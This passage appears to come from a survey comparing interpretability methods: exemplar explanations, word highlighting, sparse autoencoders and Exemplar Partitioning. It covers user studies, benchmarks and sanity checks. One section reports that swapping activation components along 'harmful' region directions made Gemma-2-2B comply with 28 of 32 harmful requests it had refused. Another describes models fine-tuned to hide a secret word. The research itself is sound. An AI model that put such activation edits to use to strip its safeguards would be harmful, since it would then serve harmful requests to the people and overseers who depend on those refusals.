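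| Label, highlighted text and written reasons | 71.8 | 83.9 |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that written explanations made people follow predictions more often without improving their accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Neither experiment included training examples, so the evidence that examples reduce over-reliance on text comes mainly from the 26 people in Chen and colleagues' study.

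### Highlighting words inside the training examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the two approaches in training-feature attribution, which retrieves the training examples most similar to the input or most influential for the prediction, then scores their words. One version calculates how an example's influence would change if each of its tokens changed slightly. Another trains a simple classifier to tell the most relevant training texts from the least relevant, and reports the words that separate them best.

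On the film reviews with ratings, the combined methods put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 48% to 99% of cases, compared with 78% for integrated gradients alone. The best combination used Euclidean distance to rank the training reviews and the simple classifier to find the words. Some combinations did worse than integrated gradients alone, so an auditor can't assume that a given combination will do better than word scores.

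Combining training exemplars with word-importance scores can also reveal words that the input doesn't contain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the influential training tweets for a model that detects offensive tweets and saw nothing unusual. Scoring the words in those tweets pointed to "white", "trash" and "!", among others. Hiding "white" changed the prediction for a third of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

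They then tested whether people could find planted clues. They altered film reviews so that certain adjectives, first names or pronouns predicted the label in the training reviews but not in the test reviews. Nine graduate students each tried three types of explanation, with ten misclassified reviews per type, and could run the model on their own texts.

| Explanation | Planted clues found (%) | Average runs of the model | Average time (minutes) |
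|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word scores | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only whole training reviews mostly gave up early. This confirms the weakness in the "3/10" case, where a reader has to work out what several long texts have in common. But the study was small, and the clues were single words, which favours highlighting. The students also didn't have to find wrong labels, a task where training reviews should have the advantage.

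Schmaltz's token-level exemplars offer a more direct match. For the review about the fright scale, a program could highlight "3/10" and retrieve the same string from the training review "My kids loved it. Scariness: 3/10.", along with its wrong label. The auditor would see both the string and the labelling error, and could then correct the label and replace the string to test its effect.

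## Comparison with features found inside the model

Highlighted words and retrieved exemplars both leave out the model's intermediate steps. For the review about the fright scale, neither shows whether the classifier has an internal signal for "numeric rating" that pushes it towards "negative". Researchers who study networks' internal computations look for such signals. They call them internal features, meaning directions or regions in a model's activation space that they take to represent a recognisable property.

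### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. The idea behind it is that a model can represent more properties than an activation has entries, if each property has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. For an activation h, the autoencoder computes

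z = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Dz + b

A, a, D and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. PRISM splits its output in a similar way, but it learns its prototypes along with the model, while a sparse autoencoder can describe any layer of a model that already exists.

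Suppose the activation at "3/10" is (3, 2), and the autoencoder has three features:

| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric ratings | (1, 0) | 2.8 |
| Children | (0, 1) | 1.9 |
| Praise for acting | (−1, 0) | 0 |

With b = 0, the reconstruction is (2.8, 1.9), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). Real dictionaries are far larger. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, a standard dictionary for the two-billion-parameter model has 16,384 features for activations with 2,304 entries.

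### Where the names come from

Training gives each feature a direction but no name. A program runs many texts through the model and collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and a person or another language model reads them and writes a short description. This method also depends on examples, but it ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature rather than by their distance from the input, and they need no labels.

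The names given to features can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature was named for mentions of living rooms, which suggests that it works in both English and French. It identified the phrase with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French (guessing gets 0.5).

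In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and recommend treating a feature's name as a hypothesis. The name should predict whether a new passage activates the feature, even if the passage was chosen to be misleading. For example, a feature named "numeric ratings" should activate on "8/10" but not on the date "3/10/2024".

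### The case for exemplars

Schmaltz prefers exemplars for three main reasons. A model's parameters are non-identifiable, so explaining a prediction by particular parameters may be arbitrary. People can inspect and correct labelled examples. Matching an input to these examples also connects the prediction to the data and to an estimate of how reliable the prediction is, as in his SDM method.

Sparse autoencoders describe activations rather than individual parameters, but the features they find still depend on the random start of training, even when the activations are the same. Exemplars have a similar problem, since the nearest one can change with the distance measure.

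The argument about inspection is stronger where labels matter. Exemplars shown with their labels would reveal that the film site had labelled favourable reviews "negative", but the passages behind a feature called "numeric ratings" would not. Supporters of features can reply that a reader of the exemplars still has to guess whether the reviews are similar because of the rating or because they are about family films. A feature can separate these two properties if its name is right.

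Uncertainty is also easier to estimate with an exemplar method because the stored examples have known outcomes. Feature strengths could be used for a similar estimate, but calibrating it would still require labelled outcomes.

### The case for internal features

Researchers can change a feature and observe the effect on the output. To change its strength from z to z′ while keeping the autoencoder's error, they replace h with

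h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

In the example, setting "numeric ratings" to zero changes the activation from (3, 2) to (0.2, 2). Suppose the rest of the classifier computes a "negative" score by subtracting half the second entry from the first. The score falls from 2 to −0.8, so the prediction changes. If the researcher had used the reconstruction without adding back its error, the score would have fallen to 1.85 before any edit, and the experiment would have mixed the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error.

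Such an edit shows what the altered activation causes, but it may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simple version, the first entry of an activation is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second entry is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers. Suppose a researcher tests the direction (1, 1) by copying the activation's value along that direction from a positive review into a negative one. This changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The prediction may change because of the second entry, which the model never used on real reviews.

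A feature that the model uses can also appear irrelevant when it is removed. If two parts of the model carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing. Likewise, removing one of a hundred similar training reviews may change nothing, even if the model learned from it.

Internal features also don't require a labelled support set. This helps when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. If they collect examples of known kinds of harmful request, they may miss other kinds that the model represents. Exemplar methods don't always need labels either. Simple retrieval works without them, unlike Schmaltz's formula, and PRISM shows that exemplars can come from ordinary text. Feature research also often needs labels later, when someone has to select the right feature from thousands.

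The strongest argument for features is that they can show how parts of a computation combine. Marks and colleagues trace sparse feature circuits, which link features in earlier layers to features in later ones and keep the reconstruction errors as separate parts. A circuit could show that a feature for "3/10" strengthens a feature for poor reviews, which then raises the "negative" score. A list of exemplars can't show this sequence. Schmaltz could reply that his formula reproduces the class with eight examples and that an auditor can measure how well its output agrees with the model's, but this wouldn't explain the intermediate steps.

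### How well the features perform against simple methods

If sparse autoencoders find the properties that a model uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 two-class datasets. They trained linear classifiers on selected features from Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five methods that used the raw activations, including K-NN. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. Adding the feature-based classifiers to the candidates slightly lowered average performance. These classifiers also gave no consistent advantage with little training data or uneven classes, and did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

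The features helped the researchers find faults in the data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and led them to examples that appeared to be mislabelled. Another responded to punctuation and led them to notice that text from ChatGPT ended with a full stop more often than human text did. However, they could also find both problems with ordinary logistic regression. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and they made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

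Results are more mixed for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change the text it generates. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame part of this on poor feature names. They matched features to user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, but prompting still worked better. The improvement came from labelled examples, which weakens the claim that the approach doesn't need them.

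Korznikov and colleagues question whether good scores show that the features are real. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

They also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some parts random or close to random. The table compares them with fully trained ones.

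| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A convincing name and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features. One of the partly random designs let directions move somewhat from their starting points, so it could still learn something. The results cast more doubt on the tests than on autoencoder features in general.

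Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an ordinary classifier when the target is already known. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when a researcher wants to explore or reuse one set of features for many questions.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, builds a dictionary of internal features from actual activations. The method sorts activations into regions without labels or gradient descent. It first subtracts a fixed centre μ from each activation a and scales the result to length one:

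φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

Each new activation in the stream then joins the region of its nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within a distance threshold. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new region.

The researcher sets the threshold as a percentile of the cosine distances between sampled activations. Raising it from the first percentile to the tenth produces fewer, larger regions.

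The result depends on the order of the data. Suppose the activations are arrows at 0°, 15° and 30°, and the threshold is 20°. In that order, the first arrow becomes an exemplar, the second joins its region, and the third starts a new region. If the arrow at 15° comes first, the other two join its region, and there is only one region.

Each region also stores the average direction of its members. In the first version of *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, the observed exemplar determined which activations joined the region and supplied the direction for interventions. The revised version still uses exemplars to form the regions, but its main intervention uses the region averages, which are called prototypes in work on classifiers.

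### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

The only direct comparison with sparse autoencoders is the concept-detection part of AxBench, on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. It covers 500 concepts, each with 144 texts for choosing a detector and 72 for testing it. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | How it uses the labelled texts | Score |
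|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on activations | To learn a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region average | To choose a region | 0.937 |
| Classifier that only counts words | To learn word weights | 0.931 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature | To choose a feature | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplar | To choose a region | 0.832 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the matching name | Not at all | 0.755 |

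Both rows for Exemplar Partitioning use the first-percentile threshold. The first version of the paper reported 0.881, below the best autoencoder feature, so the lead appeared only in the revision. The lead also depends on averaging, because a single observed activation, though easier to trace to its source, detects concepts much less well at this threshold. Exemplars reached 0.914 with a finer threshold and 18,674 regions.

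The word-counting classifier never uses the model's activations, yet it beats the best autoencoder feature and nearly matches the region averages. A method could therefore do well on the benchmark by responding to typical vocabulary, so a high score doesn't establish that its regions match the model's own concepts. The last row is more informative about names. AxBench took its concepts from the descriptions of these features, but the feature with the matching description was a much worse detector than the best feature selected using labelled texts.

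Rumbelow's dictionary used 3.6 million tokens, about 1,100 times fewer than the four billion used to train the autoencoder. She points out that this ratio does not measure total computation, because her method also compares each activation with the exemplars. She did not train an autoencoder on 3.6 million tokens, which would have shown how many of the four billion tokens the autoencoder needed.

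The two methods mostly find different things. Using layer 12, Rumbelow compared the 100 top-scoring tokens for each region with those for each autoencoder feature. At the tenth percentile, about one region in five had a close match among the features, but only 0.3% of the features had a close match among the 203 regions. With 20,295 regions, the share of matched features rose to 4–7%. She cautions that a poor match doesn't prove that either method has missed a concept.

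Regions also discard information. A linear classifier given only how often a text's tokens fell into each of the 203 regions was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for one given the full activations. Rumbelow describes this as keeping 82% of the accuracy. If the classes were balanced, so that guessing would score 50%, the region-based classifier would keep only about 62% of the other's improvement over guessing.

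### Changing regions and finding hidden words

To test whether regions affect behaviour, Rumbelow collected 1,176 harmful requests and 1,176 harmless ones. At layer 18 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 99% of the harmful requests fell into regions with no harmless ones. Clustering the requests by their wording placed only 27% of them in such groups, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the separation.

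In each activation, she then replaced the component along the harmful regions' average directions with the corresponding component for harmless regions. At layer 14, the model complied with 28 of 32 harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the harmful component without adding the harmless one had no effect, and neither did removing random directions. At layer 18, where the regions separated the requests best, the full replacement worked on only 7 of 32. Exemplars can therefore show how a model groups its inputs without showing where a change would alter its behaviour.

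Rumbelow also studied 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give clues about a secret word without saying it. She looked for regions that each fine-tuned model entered but the original model did not, and listed the vocabulary words closest to each region's average. In 17 models, the secret word was among the four closest words for at least one region. In two more, a region's closest words were clearly related to the secret word.

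These counts use the known answer to pick the best region. When a simple rule selected only the two regions that the fine-tuned model entered most often relative to the original, the secret word was among the top four in 13 models. In a separate test, showing a guesser the top region's words improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag".

### The limits of regions

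A region groups activations by the properties that affect them most. Rumbelow illustrates this with prompts that have one colour in brackets and another at the end. A coarse dictionary had three regions, one for each final colour. A finer one had six, one for each ordered pair of colours, but no region ever represented the bracketed colour alone. A sparse autoencoder is designed to give each property its own direction, so that it can recognise new combinations.

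The same problem could affect the "3/10" classifier. If topic affects the activations more than the rating does, a coarse region will contain reviews on one topic, such as family films. A finer dictionary may split each topic into reviews with ratings and reviews without them, but it won't produce one region for all ratings. But the model may represent ratings differently in each topic, in which case a single "numeric ratings" feature would be misleading.

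Rumbelow lists other limits. The names describe the most obvious property that members share and can miss weaker ones. She has not compared cosine distance with other measures. An activation that is close to two regions isn't necessarily the sum of their properties.

The dependence on data order can be at least partly measured. She rebuilt the dictionary in five orders and matched the regions by cosine similarity. Large regions whose members pointed in similar directions changed least. The 20% of regions that she predicted would be most stable had an average match of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom 20%. A researcher can make this prediction from one dictionary and set aside the regions predicted to be unstable.

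*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from Guide Labs, argues that a sparse feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a cause of the output. Its Steerling-8B model instead uses concepts built in during training. For each output, the model reports the contribution of these concepts, the prompt words that mattered, and similar training texts.

### An experiment to compare the explanations

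The benchmarks above test whether a method can detect a concept or change a model, but not whether its explanation helps someone understand a particular prediction. A better comparison would test how well people predict what the model will do when the input changes, as Hase and Bansal did with prototypes and word scores.

Every participant would see a review and the model's prediction. One group would also see the review's nearest exemplars with their labels, another would see the strongest internal features with their names, and a control group would see no explanation. Everyone would then predict the model's label for altered reviews, written by people who had not seen the explanations. Some would change the rating from "3/10" to "8/10", while others would keep the rating and change the topic or translate the review into French.

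If the model relies on the rating, a correctly named feature should help people predict the effect of changing the rating. If the name is wrong or applies only to English, the feature should mislead them on some of the altered reviews. Exemplars should help more than named features when the important pattern has no simple name, and less when several properties occur together in every retrieved review.

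Participants must not see activations or neighbours for the altered review, because these would reveal part of the model's response. As in Hase and Bansal's study, half of the model's predictions should be wrong. One further group could see random exemplars and another could see random features, to measure the effect of having more to read.

The study would also need roughly 1,400 independent answers per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, assuming people were right about 65% of the time.
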